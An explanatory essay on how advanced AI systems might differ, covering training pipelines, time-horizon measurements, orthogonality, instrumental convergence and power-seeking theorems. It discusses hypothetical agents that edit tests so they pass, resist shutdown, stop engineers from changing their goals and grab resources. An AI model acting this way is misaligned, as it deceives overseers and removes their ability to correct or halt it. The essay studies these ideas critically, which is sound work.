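# How advanced AI systems could differ, and how scenarios are used to model the range of outcomes

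## The question and the background it needs

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and governments argue about when it will arrive and what it will do, and they often treat "the AI" as a single system with one character. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much AI systems can differ and how much their developers narrow the range of possible systems.

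Two familiar predictions about advanced AI, one pessimistic and one optimistic, each take reasoning that is plausible for some systems and apply it to every system anybody will ever build. The pessimistic prediction is that advanced AI will seek power. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off, so a capable enough system will go after those things. The optimistic prediction is that advanced AI will do as it is told, because it is software without appetites, its makers train it to follow instructions, and customers wouldn't pay for it otherwise.

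Some advanced AI systems could easily turn out to seek power while others do as they are told. Pessimists could accept this and keep most of their worry, since a single power-seeking system might do the damage if it were capable enough. Optimists would lose more of their case, because knowing that most systems will obey is much less reassuring than knowing that all of them will. Variety among AI systems is neither good nor bad news in itself, but if systems vary a lot, a clean safety test of one company's product gives little reason to trust another company's.

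### Possible, likely and actual behaviour

People who argue about what AI will do often confuse three questions: which designs are possible, which designs somebody is likely to build, and how a given design will behave. A design here means what a system consists of and how its developers made it, including its architecture, training data, training objective, tools and setting. Philosophy and computer science address which designs are possible, a subject writers often discuss as "the space of possible minds". What gets built depends on money, engineering and law. Testing provides the best evidence about behaviour, at least for systems that already exist.

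Many bad arguments about advanced AI treat what is conceivable, or what developers intend, as evidence enough of what they will actually build. For example, someone might argue that advanced AI will be terrible for humans because most conceivable goals would be terrible for humans if a powerful system pursued them. But nobody picks a design at random from everything conceivable, so the argument needs a further premise about what developers actually make. Someone else might argue that AI products will behave well because companies will only build what their customers want. That premise is about what companies aim for, and a developer can aim for one behaviour and get another.

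A formula shows how the pieces fit together. If developers are going to build exactly one design, the chance of some behaviour B is

P(B) = Σ P(d) × P(B | d)

where d runs over the possible designs, P(d) is the chance that d is the one they build, and P(B | d) is the chance that d shows the behaviour. Take two designs and some invented numbers. The first has a 70% chance of being the one built and a 5% chance of seeking power; the second has a 30% chance of being built and a 50% chance of seeking power. The total is 0.035 + 0.15, or 18.5%, which is a poor description of either design. If developers build both, and the two behave independently, the chance that at least one seeks power is 1 − (0.95 × 0.50), or 52.5%. Nothing about either design has changed between the two calculations. Only the number of systems in the world has.

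### How developers build a present system

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input becomes an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of making one into stages, and two developers can make different choices at every stage.

Developers first gather a vast amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out what they don't want. One company may remove dangerous biology while another leaves it in. In the next stage, pre-training, a language model is given a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to whatever word or fragment of a word comes next. If it gave the true continuation a probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small.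 An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. The network learns whatever patterns help it predict, including rules of grammar and facts such as the boiling point of water, without anyone programming them in. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Most leading developers use some version of the same architecture, the transformer, so the differences between their models at this stage probably come more from data and scale than from architecture.

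Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions exist on the internet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's judgements of which answers are better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs. Systems can diverge widely at this stage because companies choose whose judgements count, which tasks to reward and how heavily to weight helpfulness against refusal. An automatic check also rewards anything that passes it, including a trick the developer never thought of. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the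 time of use, so post-training matters more than it used to. Systems can also become more alike, because a developer can train a "student" model on the outputs of another developer's "teacher" model, and the student takes on some of the teacher's abilities.

The trained model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers add filters that block certain requests or answers, and they add software called scaffolding that lets a model use tools and keep notes. Usually, the model produces text that the scaffolding interprets as a command. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Through this loop, a text-predicting model can edit files and buy things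 online.

The choice of scaffolding affects what a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the testing nonprofit METR, describes trying a model on a small practice set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures before measuring its performance. Developers can also release one model as two products with different safeguards. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on vendors' announcements, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted or that use its security product. The two may therefore respond differently to a request for help attacking a network. Developers also keep updating systems after release, so a product's behaviour may change even if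 its name doesn't.

### Goals, agents and misalignment

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and adjusting them in response to the results. A goal here is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about across different circumstances, so if one route is blocked, the system tries another. This definition leaves open whether the system wants anything in the way a person does. A program that responds to an error by reading the documentation and rewriting its plan is a much clearer example of an agent than a thermostat, which barely qualifies.

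A trained system's "goal" can refer to several things that may not match. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. During training, its developers rewarded it whenever the program passed a set of tests. It may have learned to fix bugs, or it may have learned to get the tests to pass, editing them if necessary. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, what the developers rewarded was a poor stand-in for what they intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learned a goal that fitted the training examples but produces unintended behaviour in new situations.

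Misalignment generally means that a system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly, to include conflict with the intentions, values or norms of users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI that faithfully helps its developer commit fraud is aligned under the narrow definition but badly misaligned under the broad one. The claim that AI "will do as it is told" concerns alignment in something like the narrow sense, and does not specify who gives the instructions.

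### Levels of capability, and the speed between them

"Advanced AI" overlaps with the better-known term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction and checking, defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The report also shows that forecasts depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that it cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although both could be called "human-level AI".

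Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it could last months or decades. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of the next AI. Some writers use this term for any such speed-up, and others only for AI that builds its successor with no human help.

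Writers disagree about how close the stronger version is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi offers what he calls a naive extrapolation that puts it possibly less than a year away, and he thinks the result would probably be catastrophic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam looks at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and argues that influential forecasts greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can handle.

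Much of that dispute turns on one measurement, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls off with length, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For an 80% success rate the task has to be shorter, by a factor of 4^(1/b).

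A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are also new to each task, so they are closer to a freelancer on the first day than to an employee who knows the project.

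Equal multiples on this scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This matters for anyone extending a straight line on the usual chart.

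### How capable systems are in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures are internal, and the closest thing to an outside check on a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had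 redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the reasoning on trust. Models' judgement lags well behind their coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account. On this evidence, present systems are not yet advanced AI in the sense defined above, though they already do a fair amount of skilled work, and the strongest ones inside the companies are not on sale.

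### Scenarios, forecasts and probability models

Nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so people preparing for one have to reason about possible futures. Two of the three tools they use are scenarios and forecasts. A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way events could go, with no claim that they will. A family with a flight to catch might describe this one: "There's a jam on the ring road, then a long queue at security, and the gate closes before we get there." A forecast estimates how likely an outcome is, such as "There's a 5% chance we miss the flight."

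A probability model is a way to calculate such a number from its parts. Say the family has 130 minutes. The drive and the airport formalities normally take 80, a jam adds 40, and a long queue adds 30. The family can still catch the flight with either delay alone, but both together bring the total to 150 minutes and they miss it. If a jam happens one day in five and a long queue one day in four, and the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1/5 × 1/4, or 5%. If the same public holiday causes both, so that every jam comes on a day with a long queue, the chance is 20%. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because they make different assumptions about how the delays are connected. A family told only "5%" would not know that the figure depends on such an assumption.

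Bengio and colleagues use both scenarios and forecasts for AI. They present four OECD scenarios in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible but attach no probability to any, so a reader who gives each a 25% chance is adding a forecast that the OECD did not make. They also cite a pilot study that asked for the chance that AI would make six years' worth of recent progress in two years. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters. Unlike the scenarios, these answers are forecasts, so events can eventually count against them.

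## How many kinds of AI are possible

Every scenario or forecast about advanced AI assumes something about what kind of system will exist. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s that the possible kinds are far more varied than people tend to imagine. They are probably right, but many writers overestimate how much this implies about the systems people will actually build.

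### The space of possible minds

Computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds" starts from the premise, quoted in Philip Ball's *The Book of Minds*, that there is clearly more than one sort of mind. Adults differ from infants and humans from chimpanzees, and identical computers can behave very differently when they run different programs. Sloman wanted researchers to stop dividing the world into things with minds and things without. According to Ball, he proposed that they survey what different systems can do, such as recognise a face or solve a problem, and then explain what enables them to do it. He expected the space of minds to have many gaps and extremes rather than form a line from simple to clever, and he gave even a thermostat a place in it.

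*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes a space that includes the minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every AI that anyone might build. "Space" is a metaphor in which each design is a point and similar designs are close together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this idea to warn against assuming that AIs will resemble humans. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, quotes his description of a map of possible minds. All humans fit in a tiny circle in one corner, a slightly larger circle holds all biological life, and the rest of the map holds every other possible mind. Humans are so close together because we are one species with one kind of brain. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, points to the cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus that we all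 share. An AI need not have anything like them, so it is a mistake to picture AIs as a foreign tribe with odd customs, since the members of such a tribe would still be human.

One scheme, which Yampolskiy collects from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sorts minds by how many bodies they control: one, several, a changing number, or none in the usual sense. Today's chatbots are already very different from human minds. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, places them in a little-explored region of the space of possible minds, since they use language fluently but have no body.

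### A proof that there are infinitely many minds

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to make the idea precise by treating minds as programs. He defines a mind as a program that shows intelligence when it runs in a suitable body, such as a robot or a character in a simulated world. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a number, so every mind has its own number.

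Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many possible minds starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. The mind is copied, and the copy's favourite number is changed to N + 1. If a single fact is enough to make two minds distinct, the copy is a new mind, and the step can be repeated forever. The set is infinite but countable, meaning the minds could be listed one after another, like the whole numbers. Yampolskiy also gives a version that changes the mind's design instead of its knowledge, by adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

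The proof is valid, but what it shows depends almost entirely on what counts as a new mind. M and its copy may behave identically except when asked for their favourite number. By the same standard, a person who learns the capital of Peru becomes someone else, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that his idea implies this when taken to the extreme. Anyone deciding whether to trust an AI can ignore such differences. Differences in response time matter more, because a mind that takes a year to answer is at a severe disadvantage against one that takes a second.

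We also can't infer proportions from the fact that infinitely many minds are possible. Repeatedly changing the favourite number of a mind that is kind to humans gives infinitely many kind minds, and the same method gives infinitely many cruel ones. The minds on an infinite list can't all be equally likely to exist either, because probabilities have to add up to 1. If each mind had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, and if each had the same probability above zero, the total would be infinite. Yampolskiy reasonably leaves the distribution of minds for future research, but without it he has no basis for his closing remark about the "inhumanity of most possible minds".

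Counting behaviours is more useful. Suppose a tester puts 40 yes-or-no questions to each AI and treats two systems as the same when all their answers match. Even this short questionnaire allows 2^40 possible sets of answers, just over a trillion. The tester can also compare answers without deciding what counts as a single mind, which is a problem with existing systems. One language model holds conversations with many users at once, on chips in different data centres, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a single mind spans all these conversations, or even lasts through one.

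### The trillion-bit argument

Yudkowsky also argued that the size of the space should make people suspicious of general claims about minds. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, enough to store a neural network with about 60 billion weights at 16 bits each. Counting only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 designs, a number with about 301 billion digits. A claim that all these minds have some property has that many chances to fail, because one exception would refute it, and a claim that at least one has the property has just as many chances to be true. An Arbital article has the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which still allow far more designs than anyone could examine.

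A little probability shows where the argument gets its force. If each of n designs has a chance q of being an exception, and the designs are independent of each other, then

P(no exceptions) = (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a million and n is ten million, the chance of finding no exceptions is about 1 in 22,000. If n is 2 to the power of a trillion, that chance is effectively zero unless q is astronomically small.

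But the designs aren't independent, and a single reason can rule out exceptions among all of them. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none is prime, because they are all divisible by 2. Some claims about AI are similar. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, implies that no program can reliably determine, for every program, whether it will behave in some specified way. If AIs are programs, no AI will ever be an infallible judge of all other programs, however many designs there are. Also, many trillion-bit strings don't encode a mind, so nobody knows how many of the 2 to the power of a trillion strings could be counterexamples to a claim about all AIs.

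I think the argument works best against someone who says that every AI must behave a certain way merely because they can't imagine one that doesn't. Failing to imagine an exception doesn't show that none exists, so they need a reason that covers every design.

The range of possible AIs affects how to read sentences that begin "AI will", such as "AI will seek power". One exception would refute the claim that every possible AI will seek power. The claim that some possible AI would seek power is almost certainly true, but it gives no reason to worry about any particular system. Usually, the speaker means that the systems companies are going to build will seek power. This claim covers relatively few designs, so the total number of possible designs is almost irrelevant to it.

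Counting the possible designs gives the number of values d can take in the formula from the previous section, but not P(d), the chance that somebody builds each one. The designs people build can be very different from most possible designs, just as nearly every book in a shop is readable even though nearly every possible string of a million letters is gibberish.

The variety of possible AI designs can be encouraging as well as alarming. Arbital says that most designs may share some property, but that people who dislike it may be able to find an unusual design without it. However, people could know that a safe design exists among 2 to the power of a billion designs and still not know which one it is.

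### Whether intelligence limits goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after lines at right angles, because intelligence and goals could vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. He was rejecting the view that AI systems would become less varied at the highest levels of intelligence because any sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is worth wanting.

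In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, though he concedes that this isn't true of literally every goal. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe couldn't function. By intelligence he means effectiveness at achieving goals in varied situations, which need not include wisdom or decency.

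Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematically defined, idealised agent that collects reward about as well as any system could. No computer could run it, but the same mathematics works whatever the reward is for. He then imagines a designer with AIXI-like powers that has some goal G and wants to build an agent that could actually exist to pursue it. If no capable agent with goal G were possible, this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed. Armstrong finds it very hard to believe that both would fail, and for most goals so do I. His argument shows how much a sceptic must accept, but it doesn't prove the sceptic wrong.

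For human-level AI, he argues from the variety of human goals. People include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and if a person can have a goal, a machine of similar ability presumably can too. Threats widen the range further, because someone held at gunpoint may put all their skill into whatever the gunman wants without becoming any less intelligent. A designer could make a program as a whole pursue G by building in both roles, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and punishes failure, and a capable part that works to avoid punishment.

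Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because whatever process produces it might always lead to the same few goals. He replies that the builders have goals too, and will try to stop their system from drifting away from those goals. The convergence would therefore have to happen even when the builders know about it and are working to prevent it.

Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, connected to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks what each of its options would lead to and picks the best one for G, so the pair behaves like a superintelligent agent with that goal. He concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that oracles are possible. However, the human-level AI may not think of the best options to ask about, even if the oracle's answers are perfect. Armstrong could let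 it ask the oracle for plans as well, but then he is assuming more about what the oracle can do.

One objection to the thesis comes from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If morality is a matter of fact, a superintelligence might discover it as it would discover facts about physics. Armstrong cites a related argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. But the objection works only if knowing what is right is enough to make an agent do it. People often do things they know are wrong, so moral realism on its own doesn't refute the thesis.

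A moral realist could answer that a chess computer isn't a general reasoner, and that a being that ignores moral reasons isn't fully intelligent. That is a legitimate way to use the word, but a machine that ignored moral reasons and was extremely good at achieving its aims could do just as much damage whether or not we called it intelligent.

Some goals require more understanding than a simple system has. A thermostat can't aim at a fair constitution, because it has no way to represent one. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis avoids this problem because it covers only highly intelligent agents. A stronger objection is that an agent's goals may affect how intelligent it can become. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as separate from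 an agent's goals and limitations. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity and on wanting to cooperate and imitate.

If machines are similar, a system that cares only about paperclips might never learn enough to be dangerous. But it might explore the world because knowledge helps it make paperclips, or someone might train a curious system and change its goal afterwards. Mitchell's point probably makes some combinations of intelligence and goals harder to reach, but not impossible.

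Even if Armstrong is right, the thesis doesn't show that bad goals are likely. He notes that real teams will aim for a small subset of the possible goals, and he thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Agents with different goals may also behave similarly, by seeking the same means to different ends, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

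### Intelligence has many dimensions

AI systems can also differ in what they are good at. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that hardly makes it smarter than us overall. Kelly expected AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of thinking, each with its own strengths and weaknesses, because engineers can't optimise everything at once.

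The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that any way of weighting the many possible goals and environments to get a single score is arbitrary.

Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 at programming and 3 at interpreting images, while system B scores 5 and 6. If programming has weight w and images have weight 1 − w, the totals are

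A = 9w + 3(1 − w)
B = 5w + 6(1 − w)

System A ranks higher when the weight w is more than 3/7, and system B ranks higher when it is less. The properties of the two systems don't determine which weight is correct.

But if A scored higher than B at both tasks, it would rank higher under every weighting. So it makes sense to call a system that beat people at nearly everything smarter than us, and Kelly goes too far when he calls the phrase meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim, more carefully, that such a system is much less likely than one that far exceeds humans in some areas and falls short in others.

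Some of Kelly's claims look weaker now than when he made them. He wrote that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence by any measure. METR's time horizon, which is at least a measure of useful ability, has since doubled many times. His complaint that nobody had a good metric is still partly justified, because Fithian found that equal multiples on METR's scale aren't equal steps in difficulty. Kelly also predicted that a mind built to do everything would do many things passably and none very well. OpenAI estimates that its agents now do many of its shorter research tasks unaided, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests. Kelly also doubted that one system would ever outdo people at everything. That question remains open, and he acknowledged that he could be wrong.

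If Kelly is right about trade-offs, an AI's weaknesses should lie in whatever its developers gave up to make it good at something else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, by contrast, call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and errors in ways unfamiliar in people, so it should sometimes fail in surprising ways even in areas where it excels.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally labels pictures well gets it wrong. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Critics had earlier taken the errors as evidence that the programs had never grasped the concepts. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), an intelligence can differ from ours in what it knows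 and in the distinctions it uses to organise that knowledge. These programs seem to differ from us in the distinctions they use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the programs' mistakes to optical illusions, which people don't treat as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

A tester therefore can't find an AI's weak points from what people find difficult alone. A system that makes a ridiculous mistake may still be generally capable, and one with a high IQ score may be unable to manage a warehouse. GPT-5's uneven results on METR tasks that take people similar amounts of time are a mild example.

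How far a tester can generalise from one result depends on how closely a system's abilities are linked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the links are weak, but they draw mainly on research on animals and people, so the strength of the links in AI systems still has to be measured. Until someone has measured it for a given system, it is safer to test that system on the actual work it will do, in the conditions where it will do it.

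## Why different AI systems might still act alike

Forecasting what advanced AI will do would be much easier if very different systems behaved alike for some common reason. There are examples of this in both biology and engineering. Wings evolved separately in insects, birds and bats because flying is useful to many kinds of animal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) points out that image-recognition networks reliably learn to detect edges, which suggests that edges help with many different tasks.

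People give two main reasons why different advanced AI systems might act alike. Systems with different goals may need the same means to achieve them, and competition may eliminate systems that lack certain traits.

### Drives that come from having a goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win games while turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. It would play better with more computers, so it has a reason to get them, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk about the paper, he compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

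Omohundro's argument applies however the system is built, but it assumes a lot about the system. The system has to choose the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and it has to understand the world well enough to see that being off would interfere with that goal. Its goal also has to be about the world. If a chess robot's goal were to make a stored count of its wins as large as possible, it could raise the count without playing chess. Some of the drives also require a system that can alter its own software or hardware. The effects of such changes, good or bad, last as long as the system exists, so it has a reason to study itself and clarify its goals before changing anything.

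Omohundro also expected self-improvement to make systems more alike in how they choose. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles and never be better off. Trading partners can exploit inconsistencies like this, so a self-improving AI would have a reason to remove its own before anyone took advantage of them. It would end up weighing outcomes by a single consistent measure of value, whatever its original design. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less sure, because fixing every inconsistency takes effort and an agent that never meets anyone out to exploit it loses little by leaving some in place.

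Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. His thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, for example, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with almost anything else they want to do. He listed five such things, each of which depends on certain conditions.

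| What the agent would pursue | Why it helps | When the reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | It can go on working towards its goal | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can do the work |
| Keeping its final goal | A future self with another goal would work for something else | Others will deal with it only if it adopts a new goal, such as keeping promises |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | It makes better decisions | It already has good advice, or learning costs more than it is worth |
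| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Development costs too much, or the goal rules the technology out |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computers serve almost any goal | It can't turn them into anything useful, or rivals already hold them |

Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent could use. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check them, because each check slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded. But it would continue only if using the resources had no downside for it, it had nothing better to do, and it valued even tiny increases in that chance. A system that stops when it is 99% sure would not keep using resources on further checks.

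In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the claim that a rational agent would protect its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't being irrational in this way. This seems right about a goal that fades by itself. It is less convincing about an AI that sees an engineer coming to rewrite its goal, because the AI still has the old goal until the engineer finishes, and stopping the engineer would serve that goal.

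Bostrom didn't think convergence would let anyone predict particular actions. People might be confident that a superintelligence would look for resources and still have no idea whether it would trade shares, break into a data centre or do something no human has thought of.

### Why useful things aren't always worth pursuing

The second half of Bostrom's thesis doesn't follow from the first. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to build a supercomputer first, because that would delay the delivery.

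Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent needs less time and material to get the same thing, whatever it wants. But greater ability doesn't reduce a downside that comes from the agent's values, such as a reluctance to steal.

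Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about values. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that predicting a catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

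An AI could be misaligned without being likely to disempower humans. Thorstad's example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it would accept disempowering humans to achieve it. Thorstad doubts anyone has shown that training will produce such extreme goals. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons.

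That is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does as an agent with real tools. Thorstad also asks what a wide range of agents would do, while a single system might be enough to cause a disaster. But he is right to separate the claims, because many kinds of agent could have a mild preference for more resources without being willing to take them by force.

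### A fork with three endings

Agents with unknown goals can still be partly predictable. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to end state A, where it stays for good. Going right takes it to a junction, where it can choose between end states B and C. Nobody knows what the agent values, so the values of A, B and C are modeled as independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties.

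If an agent can reach end state A by going left and either B or C by going right, and each is equally likely to be the best of the three, then going right is best for two thirds of goals. With one end state on the left and n on the right, the fraction is n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% when n is 999.

The effect depends on the agent making the second choice itself. If a coin toss at the junction decides between B and C, going right is worth the average of the two, and A beats that average exactly half the time when the distribution is symmetric. The agent must also care about more than the next step. Otherwise it compares A with the junction itself, and if the junction's value is another draw from the same distribution, the odds are again even.

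### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy yields the most reward possible in that world. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

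By "power" they mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they take a range of reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from s under each one, and average the results:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If the values in the fork are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, end state A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Going right therefore counts as seeking power, even though the agent takes nothing from anyone.

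The proof relies on a symmetry between goals. If a goal values A, B and C at 10, 3 and 1, going left is best. Swapping the values of A and B makes going right best. The same swap pairs each goal that favours left with its own counterpart that favours right, so at least as many goals favour right as left. The goals that value C at 10 also favour right, so of the six ways to assign the three numbers, two favour left and four favour right.

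The general theorem applies when the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, so that relabelling the states would fit the smaller set inside the larger one. It also requires some conditions on how the agent can reach those states. When all these conditions hold, at least as many shuffled versions of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues use "most" goals to mean most of these shuffled versions, and they acknowledge that some versions may be much more likely than others in practice.

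"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" includes a result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over the long run. It treats shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, and for most goals the best state to end up in is a different one. Standing idle forever at any one spot on the floor is also not the best outcome for most goals, but a robot can still cross that spot on its way elsewhere. It can't pass through shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

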